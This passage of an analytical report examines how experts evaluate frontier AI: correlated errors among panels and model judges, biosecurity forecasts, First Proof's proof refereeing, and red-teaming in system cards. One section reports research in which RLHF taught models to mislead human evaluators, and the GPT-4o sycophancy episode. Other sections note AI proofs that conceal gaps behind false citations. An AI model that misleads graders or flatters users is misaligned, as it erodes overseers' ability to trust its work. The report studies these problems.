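| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 3.3. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however many people an organiser hires. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them "remarkably low". The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes.

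It also shows how valuable an outsider can be. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors were unrelated to those of the first ten would raise the effective number from 2.7 to 3.7, if the organiser gave that person's estimate enough weight. Adding ninety more experts like the first ten would raise it only to 3.3.

Correlated errors weaken the checking of answer keys in the same way. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of wrong keys and their errors are independent, 1 percent of wrong keys will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7 percent will.

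### How strongly do errors correlate?

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors, so measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Measuring how often experts agree is not enough, because two experts who are always right also always agree. Researchers have measured shared error in several groups, but rarely in people who evaluate frontier models.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each faced a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can still fail on the same ones. The same should apply to hard exam questions.

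*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) analysed all the studies in a large database at the Delft University of Technology. Correlations between different experts' judgements were more common than correlations among one expert's judgements. Where experts' judgements were correlated, statistical methods that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

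In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people who worked without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. When researchers combined their answers into committees that decided by majority, the committees were right 70.5 percent of the time. They would have reached 75.6 percent if the errors had been independent, so shared errors removed about two thirds of the expected gain.

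AI models seem to share errors more than experts do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent.

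Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which came from a crowd's votes. But the effective number was 2.0 on a different test, where the models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice did not depend on votes. Using models from different companies did not help much. The most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60, was one model from Anthropic and one from Google.

Kohli also estimates that ten people from the crowd would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison is too favourable to people because the crowd's majority view was the answer key, so a mistake that most of the crowd made counted as correct. The estimate also doesn't cover experts, who have more training in common than a crowd does.

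Evaluators of different kinds can have different blind spots. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 written medical cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model. When a physician missed it, the models named it in 31 to 51 percent of cases. Adding one of the better models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for newer models.

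### Where do shared errors come from?

Common training is the obvious source of shared blind spots. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, list shared biases, backgrounds and experience as reasons why experts' judgements can correlate. The 101 licensed practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine who answered the TCMQA questions had all trained in the same medical tradition. If they had all agreed on a remedy, their agreement would have shown what the tradition teaches, but not whether the remedy works.

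Experts also share errors when they rely on the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption that jurors err independently fails in courtrooms and many expert panels because their members share evidence. A reviewer who reads the author's solution before solving the problem also shares the author's evidence, and FrontierMath's early reviewers may have done this.

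Seeing another evaluator's answer can strongly influence an evaluator's own. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model and a clinician diagnosed the same cases. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, but only 3 percent of the time when it answered first. In another trial they cite, physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when they received incorrect recommendations from a model, despite 20 hours of training in the use of AI. These results are a reason for caution about recent benchmark audits, several of which gave human reviewers a model's answers or preliminary review. If the same model assists every reviewer, they can all repeat its mistakes.

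A shared rubric makes graders more consistent, but it also gives them the same blind spots. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts judged whether answers met the criteria in expert-written rubrics, and agreed with a kappa of 0.59. If a rubric for legal advice omitted a filing deadline, both graders could award full marks to an answer that would lose the client's case. The omission would not lower their kappa, even if more graders used the same rubric. Comparing two independently written rubrics could reveal such omissions.

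The models that filter a benchmark's questions can introduce a similar bias. Four of the six models that filtered the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam came from OpenAI. If the six models' errors were correlated at 0.39, as Kohli found for other models on another task, they would be equivalent to about two independent models. A question could then pass because of a weakness the models shared, even if it was not especially hard. The benchmark would contain too many such questions, and expert reviewers who checked each question separately would have no reason to notice.

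### Who sits on expert panels?

Humanity's Last Exam had a diverse group of contributors by the usual measures, drawing them from 50 countries. But they worked on different questions, so they did not correct each other's mistakes, and a much narrower group of organisers and reviewers made the final decisions. Phan and colleagues list 22 organisers, all of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI during the project.

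A broad pool of authors makes it less likely that one school's mistake affects the whole exam. But it doesn't protect individual questions, each of which would have to be solved independently by several people from different backgrounds.

Other panels are narrower, such as the mostly Yale-based team behind the physics audit and the groups of close colleagues that Epoch AI planned for its hardest FrontierMath problems. Close colleagues are best able to follow a proof, but they have probably read the same papers and may accept the same unproved claim. In a subfield with eight qualified people, several may have had the same doctoral supervisor. A shortage of experts therefore makes shared error more likely, because an organiser who can find only three checkers can hardly insist that they come from three different schools.

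The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* recruited 46 experts through a few professional networks: faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium for engineering biology, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but it also favours people who have heard the same talks and read the same reports.

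The number of countries, languages and institutions represented on a panel is only a rough guide to whether its members will make the same mistakes. Mathematicians on different continents may have learned a subject from the same English-language textbook, and colleagues in one department may disagree about its foundations. Nobody seems to have tested whether a more international panel makes fewer shared mistakes on frontier benchmarks, so the case for recruiting one rests on reasoning about how errors arise.

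### Specialists compared with other people

If specialists had no blind spots of their own, they should be more accurate than other people on questions within their field. Studies that compare only agreement can't test this. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts and a larger group of lay people rated AI models' emotional support on three qualities. Agreement was far higher between the experts:

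| Quality | Two experts | Two lay raters | Lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

(The figures for two lay raters are intraclass correlations, and the others are weighted kappas, which count a near miss as partial agreement.)

Clinical training evidently teaches people to look for the same things. It may also teach them to judge accurately, as the study's title implies, but these figures would look the same if the two experts had only learned the same doctrine. Tracking the users' wellbeing afterwards could show whose ratings predicted it better.

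Forecasts provide a better test because the right answer eventually becomes known. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments when AI models would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The winter 2025–2026 update of NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperform virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialties.

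Most of the panel erred by more than five years in the same direction, so a bigger panel recruited in the same way would probably have made the same mistake. The mistake also affected the experts' view of the danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models reached this level. Anyone who relied on the lower figure because the capability seemed years away would have been using an outdated estimate almost immediately.

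The biologists' networks can't fully explain the error, because the generalists also expected the capability around 2030. A wider cause seems more likely, such as both groups extrapolating from models that were already old. A single event also can't show whether forecasters' errors are correlated, because one surprising advance would make nearly all of them wrong in the same way, even if their errors on other questions were unrelated.

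A later survey found errors in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks related to building a virus. One group of novices could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The table gives the median forecasts for the share who would complete all three tasks:

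| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the largest errors. They may have a blind spot that comes with expertise, having forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. The groups of forecasters were small, though, and the virologists' forecasts for the AI group did not differ from everyone else's by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.065). The trial was also small, with only 153 participants. The AI group's 5.2 percent corresponds to about four people, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 13 percent. The virologists' forecast of 40 percent is far above that range, and the generalists' 16 percent is just above it.

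The panels underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. These are different achievements, so the two surveys don't show that experts generally underestimate or overestimate AI. Within each panel, however, the experts' errors leaned the same way, so averaging did not remove them.

The second survey also shows how shared evidence produces agreement. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and saw each other's forecasts. They then forecast what share of novices with AI models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and the middle half of their answers fell between 6 and 7.5 percent. This narrow range is not strong evidence of certainty, because the forecasters had all seen the same result, which depended on about four people.

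### Why two models that agree may both be wrong

The same caution applies when AI models agree. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) generated astronomy questions from older papers, then had raters read summaries of later papers and label each question as answered, partly addressed, raised again but still open, or not addressed. Two human raters labelled 90 questions and agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. Two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90, with a kappa of 0.60.

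Without an independent answer to check against, the models' agreement can't show whether they are better judges than the two people. The two people agree so little that they can't both be mostly right. The models may agree because they both interpreted the papers correctly, or because they were trained on similar text and interpret a vague label in the same way.

Other results from the study show that models can agree without being accurate. When Mao ran an older model, GPT-4.1, on the same questions a second time, its labels were nearly the same as before (kappa of 0.91 to 0.95), so the second run added almost no information about whether the labels were right. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with each other more than the two frontier models did, with a kappa of 0.71, partly because both almost never used the label "answered".

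Mao also tested GPT-4.1 on 90 questions, each paired with papers retrieved for a different question, so the correct label was almost always "not addressed". The model still labelled 18 of the questions as having received attention. A judge can therefore be highly consistent and still be wrong in about a fifth of cases on such a test.

The study also does not show that human experts are poor judges of research questions. One of the two human raters was Mao, who took part as a non-expert, and the other was a professional annotation team. They disagreed partly about how strict to be. Mao labelled 9 questions as not addressed, and the team labelled 24. Mao blames the label definitions more than the raters, and warns that an evaluator who had checked only whether the models agreed with each other would have greatly overestimated their reliability. Each frontier model's agreement with the professional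 team was only 0.21.

### Measuring shared error among frontier experts

The idea that the people who write and check frontier benchmarks share errors is still an inference from their training, recruitment and working methods. Amoei and colleagues propose a way to measure shared error between a clinician and a model, and it would work equally well for two human experts. Both judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, and the organiser counts the cases in which both are right, only one is wrong, or both are wrong.

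In an invented example, one judge is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the other in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases. The actual figure is 1.5 percent, about twice as high, even though the correlation between their errors is only 0.10.

Proving that two judges are nearly independent takes a very large number of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair whose shared failures exceed 1.2 times the expected rate. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. For comparison, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions.

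A strong correlation is much easier to detect, and Epoch AI could test for one using the 147 faulty problems from the first version of FrontierMath. It could give each original problem to two mathematicians who had not seen the correction and count how many errors both missed. If each missed 30 percent of the errors, both would miss about 13 of the 147 if their oversights were independent, and about 22 if the correlation were 0.3. If each mathematician spent five hours per problem at $90 an hour, the experiment would cost about $132,000. Epoch AI could also compare pairs from the same research group with pairs from different groups to find out whether an outside checker is worth the effort of finding one.

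## Can experts grade a model that outperforms them?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could see at a glance that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying. An expert can therefore sometimes grade a model that solves problems the expert cannot. Evaluators increasingly have to rely on this difference, since the best models score well above specialists on tests such as GPQA.

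Checking is much easier than solving when the answer contains its own evidence. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so the checker only has to examine that case. A tester can run a program without knowing how to write it.

Other answers are almost as hard to check as to find. If a model gives only a number, like the count of tendons on the hummingbird's tail bone, a checker without an answer key has to work it out again. If a model reports that no published study contradicts a treatment, a reviewer has to repeat the search. An argument that skips its hardest step can take even longer to check, because the checker has to fill in the step or find out that it is false.

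When a test has an answer key, experts do most of their work before the test. Once somebody has solved a question correctly, marking a model's answer takes little skill. A group of experts who each write questions can therefore grade a model that knows more than any one of them, provided that each expert answered their own questions correctly.

### A test that most virologists fail

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, has an answer key of this kind. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. This is the test on which forecasters in 2025 expected models to need several more years to match teams of virologists. The virologists in the comparison could use the internet and averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen for their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent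 of the virologists on the questions in their specialties.

Both scores look low because an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true statements in a list and no false ones. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 74 percent of the statements correctly would get 22 percent of the questions right, and someone who judged 85 percent correctly would get 44 percent right. The virologists may have known much more than their score suggests, although the model still scored higher.

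A virologist who misses more than three quarters of such questions could not reliably mark o3's answers from memory. But the test measured how well virologists answer questions, and they might be better at checking answers. A specialist could recognise the right explanation for a failed experiment without having thought of it, but could also accept a plausible explanation that is wrong. Finding out which happens more often would require experts to read and judge whole arguments, as they do in the mathematics benchmark First Proof.

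### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, all mathematicians at American universities, run First Proof, a test of AI models. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not published the solutions. A model has to write a proof, so graders can't just check its answer against a known number.

First Proof's organisers put their first batch of ten problems online in February 2026 and gave anyone a week to try them with any AI system. There was no formal grading, only a message board. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the models together solved at least six of the ten, but that some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". OpenAI, which tried all ten with an internal model, also warns in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard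 to establish without expert review.

The second batch, in June, had proper refereeing. The organisers ran four systems themselves, giving each up to 24 hours without human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check or improve each other's work.

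The problems' authors suggested referees, and three specialists agreed to serve for each problem. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days and read proofs labelled only with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three of them graded each proof, and the organisers combined their recommendations into one of four verdicts:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining objections are about style.
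- Minor revisions: the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct, or inadequate citations.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant further work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. Referees chose minor over major revisions if they judged that another specialist could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the fix. They could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof lower than minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations.

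| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof, but no system passed more than six. Technical errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6. It would probably have passed that problem, its seventh, because two other systems built on the same OpenAI model solved it.

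Grading cost far more than producing the proofs. If the referees worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per proof. At $90 an hour, Mercor's average rate, their time would cost about $1,100 per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its proofs for less than $12 each.

Even so, the referees checked the proofs in much less time than people had needed to solve some of the problems. Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, took the people who posed it four to five weeks to prove. ProofCouncil proved the result by a different route, and all three referees judged its proof essentially flawless during the two-day meeting, so specialists can evidently verify an argument that is new to them.

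However, the referees had help that evaluators of stronger models may lack. Mathematicians had already solved every problem, and another specialist had checked each solution. The referees compared the AI proofs with these solutions in their reports, so they knew the right answer and roughly where the difficulty lay. At least one referee had a direct connection to the problem. A reviewer of Problem 2 complained that a proof did not cite "mine", meaning a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem.

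### Where the referees split

The published summaries mention no case in which one referee passed a proof and another rejected it. Most of the disagreements they mention are between neighbouring grades. One referee chose minor revisions for ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 1, and the other considered the proof essentially flawless. All three referees of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 10 recommended major revisions, but one placed the proof on the border with rejection.

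The hardest case was ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 8, about abstract structures called matroids. The proof relied on a "fact" attributed to two earlier papers, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true. They spent a long time looking for a proof and found some ideas, but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. Everyone accepted that ProofCouncil's proof had a gap, but the referees disagreed about how much work the repair would take, and debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection. The organisers rejected it.

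The referees agreed with each other much more than the business experts in EuroExec did. The explicit rule about repairs probably helped, and correctness in mathematics is less subjective than the quality of business advice. The referees also had instructions to reach their own judgements, but they were in the same place and could ask each other for clarification, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

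### Why AI proofs were hard to read

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct proofs were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

The proofs often gave the most detail where it was least useful. One proof for Problem 9 explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Others replaced the decisive step with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim. A referee could read pages of correct, routine algebra before reaching the step that determined whether the proof worked, and then have to prove it themselves.

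Many proofs also lacked the aids that mathematicians use to follow each other's arguments. None of the proofs for Problems 2 and 7 had figures, though specialists in those areas expect them. One proof used "admissible" throughout without defining it. A referee described a correct proof of Problem 6 as having its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out", which left the reader to check individual steps without knowing what they were for. An expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 10 and fix its faults, a referee estimated.

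### When a wrong proof costs points

In the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers made the scoring reflect the burden of reading a wrong proof. Thirty referees met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. They marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

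If a correct proof earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, submitting a proof that had probability p of being correct would earn 2p − 1 points on average, so a system would gain by submitting only if p were above one half. To use this rule well, it would need a realistic estimate of its own reliability.

The headline results weaken the incentive because they count only the proofs that scored at least 0.5 on average. A wrong proof doesn't lower that count, so a developer who cares only about the headline should always submit something. ProofCouncil passed nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none.

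Systems can rank differently by the number of proofs that pass than by the share of submitted proofs that pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to submit answers to five problems. Three of the five proofs it did submit passed, or 60 percent. If MerLean submitted all ten, 40 percent of its proofs passed. A mathematician with little time might reasonably prefer Siege, even though MerLean ranks higher. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, was the worst case for a reader because every proof it submitted contained major errors.

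Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but clear writing was less common. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. The best system could therefore get nine of the ten problems right and still leave the referees with a lot of work.

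Combining these results with those from June would be a mistake because the problems were new, the authors' proofs could be up to twelve pages long instead of eight, and a pass now depended on an average score instead of an editorial verdict. The October results are still good evidence that specialists could tell the five systems apart, since the systems passed between zero and nine of the same ten problems.

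Without referees, a team can learn much less from the same problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also tests its own system on the third batch, using a second language model to compare the results with the published answers. The paper describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so a system could get a good grade for stating the right theorem even if it proved it badly.

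### Training on approval can make mistakes convincing

Graders face a further problem if training makes wrong answers look right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they approve of. This works well if people approve of correct answers, but it can also reward answers that only seem correct.

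*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text or solutions to programming tasks. After RLHF, they approved of the answers more often, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming tasks.

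The models were small by present standards, and the evaluators were not elite experts, so the size of the effect may not apply to a First Proof referee with hours to spend. The time limit is less unusual, since reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had three to five minutes per question.

Developers have increasingly trained models on mathematics and code with rewards that a program can calculate, such as whether a final number is right or software passes its tests. This avoids rewarding an answer for persuading a person. Such rewards are harder to use for medical advice or a proof written in ordinary language, because somebody still has to judge the argument.

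Training on approval also caused a problem in GPT-4o, a model used by millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI later acknowledged that, before release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, and the company gave the testers' impression too little weight.

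First Proof's second batch is weak evidence that instructions can have a similar effect. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro told it not to return until it had a complete proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues mention no admission of a gap in any of its four rejected proofs. But ProofCouncil stated that it had not proved the main result in Problem 4, and the UCLA and Princeton systems both acknowledged gaps in their answers to Problem 5. The systems differed in other ways, so the prompt may not be the reason. Such admissions are very useful to referees, who can then stop looking for a complete proof.

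### What new benchmarks have to give up

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the traditional recipe for a reasoning benchmark no longer works. The recipe combines text-only tasks, a length of several hours at most for a human expert, answers that are easy to grade, and experts who do better than the models. The article, from May, recommends giving up at least one of these. The options make very different demands on experts:

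| What the benchmark gives up | Epoch AI's examples | What it still needs from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Finding the step in IKEA instructions that first uses a given part | Very little, as anyone can check the answer |
| Short tasks | A long series of card games, or writing a C compiler | Designing the task, while rules or tests decide the score |
| Easy grading | Proofs marked by the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reading and judging every answer |
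| Expert superiority | Unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check | Choosing the problems and writing the checks |

The top models scored around 40 percent on the furniture task, so they still had trouble with pictures in May. But including pictures in a test doesn't guarantee that people will outperform models. The Virology Capabilities Test includes images, and o3 beat most of the specialists on it in 2025. Longer tasks may also soon stop being difficult for models. Claude Mythos scored 80 percent on one benchmark with very long texts, where earlier models had scored below 40 percent.

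Giving up easy grading keeps the benchmark closest to real work but takes the most expert time. Epoch AI suggests relying on institutions where people already judge each other's work, such as scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story competitions. This takes advantage of established standards, but it adds work for reviewers who already have human submissions to read, and they may disagree widely about quality.

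Tasks beyond expert ability leave the most room for improvement. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open problems with computer-checked proofs, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and four other models scored zero. But a score of zero doesn't show whether a model has made no progress or is one step from a solution.

None of these options solves the problem of grading work that is better than an expert's and that no program can check. A model might propose a new theory, a treatment plan or a policy that specialists would not have thought of. The specialists could look for contradictions, test individual claims or wait for results, but they would have no answer key or better solution of their own to compare it with.

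### Errors that models miss and experts catch

A model can produce better answers than specialists and still make errors that they recognise. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that a council of chatbots from three companies vetted or improved the answers of ProofCouncil, the most successful system in June. Its proof of Problem 8 still contained false citations, which the referees found.

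In ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 5, the referees found a mistake that would have been hard for a non-specialist to see. The proof cited a result as true everywhere, but it is true only almost everywhere, meaning there can be exceptions with a total probability of zero. Those exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem. The UCLA system's proof of Problem 3 relied on a false lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 4 deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

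Other errors came from revision. Jiang and colleagues report that in the third batch, ProofCouncil's harness replaced a better argument with a worse one, and that a MerLean proof used an obsolete definition.

Model judges can also be too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with human graders on university-level proofs and found that four older models gave marks that were 0.18 to 0.36 too high on average. For comparison, human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. Newer judges may be more accurate, but a developer who relied on those four would have overestimated its models.

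These cases show that experts catch some errors, but they can't show how many errors experts miss. One way to look for false steps that all the referees missed would be to use a computer to check the 17 proofs that passed in June.

There may also be too few experts with time to check a model's work. Quanta Magazine describes a paper of nearly 100 pages that the mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote with Claude. Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. Specialists could make progress with the proof only after one of them, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago, wrote a note that simplified and clarified the arguments.

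OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems in October 2026 created much more work of this kind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Jiang and colleagues trace the three withdrawals to a shared sign error.

That leaves about 216 results without a complete computer check. At First Proof's rate of about 12 hours per proof, refereeing them would take roughly 2,700 hours, the equivalent of between five and six meetings like the one at Harvard. Longer papers would take more time, and each would need referees from its own branch of mathematics.

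## What does expert red-teaming establish about dangerous capabilities?

First Proof's referees could compare each AI proof with a human mathematician's solution. A specialist who probes a model for help with a biological weapon has no similar check. Nobody can safely carry out the model's plan to see if it works, so the result depends on the specialist's opinion of it.

Few people can give an informed opinion on whether a model has dangerous capabilities in biology or chemistry, because much of the relevant knowledge is practical skill that people learn in laboratories and seldom write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes a test with some questions that only people who have tried the procedure themselves could answer. To answer others, an outsider would have to track down a paper's author or know someone in the field.

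Secrecy further reduces the number of people who can do this work. OpenAI wrote detailed scenarios of biological and chemical misuse but showed them only to selected outsiders, because publishing them might help an attacker. Much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, and the testing of AI models for nuclear risks is also the hardest to follow from outside. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives risk findings for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy. Neither assessment includes a nuclear rating, although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists nuclear information among the risks its framework covers.

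Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because a successful attack proves that the model can carry one out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure. Experts still matter in cybersecurity. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, OpenAI's specialists noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the public version.

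### What the companies disclose

The table lists the main uses of experts reported in the 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have since released newer models.

| Exercise | Who took part | Time | Question | Use in the risk decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: expert red-teaming | Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity | Not given | How much does the model help, and is the resulting plan feasible? | Evidence that the model cannot replace a world-leading specialist |
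| Anthropic: planning exercise with Frontier Design Group | Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language-model expert | 16 hours | Can generalists with a model match specialists? | Further evidence on the same point |
| Anthropic: internal red-teaming | Its own science fellows, number not given | Not given | Can they plan a dangerous agent with the model's help? | Further evidence on the same point |
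| OpenAI: outside biology tests | SecureBio, number of staff not given | Not given | What can the model do, and what does it refuse? | Reported beside OpenAI's own tests |
| OpenAI: survey | 14 outside experts | Not given | What score should cause concern? | Helped set three provisional thresholds |
| OpenAI: workshop | 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders | Two days | What would a more dangerous model have to be able to do? | Shaped later tests and safeguards |
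| OpenAI: attempts to bypass safeguards | Four private organisations, not named | Not given | Can users get help that the rules forbid? | Evidence about the safeguards |
| OpenAI: attacks on real software | Its own security experts, number not given | Up to 41 hours of work by the model | Can the model break in without expert advice? | Evidence for the highest cyber rating |

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The threshold is defined by what elite experts can do, and Anthropic depends on other experts to judge whether the model has reached it.

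The red-teamers rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Biologists gave it a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

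The card doesn't explain what ratings would have led to the opposite decision. For example, readers can't tell what Anthropic would do if one expert gave a 4 and the rest gave a 2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, although he agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold.

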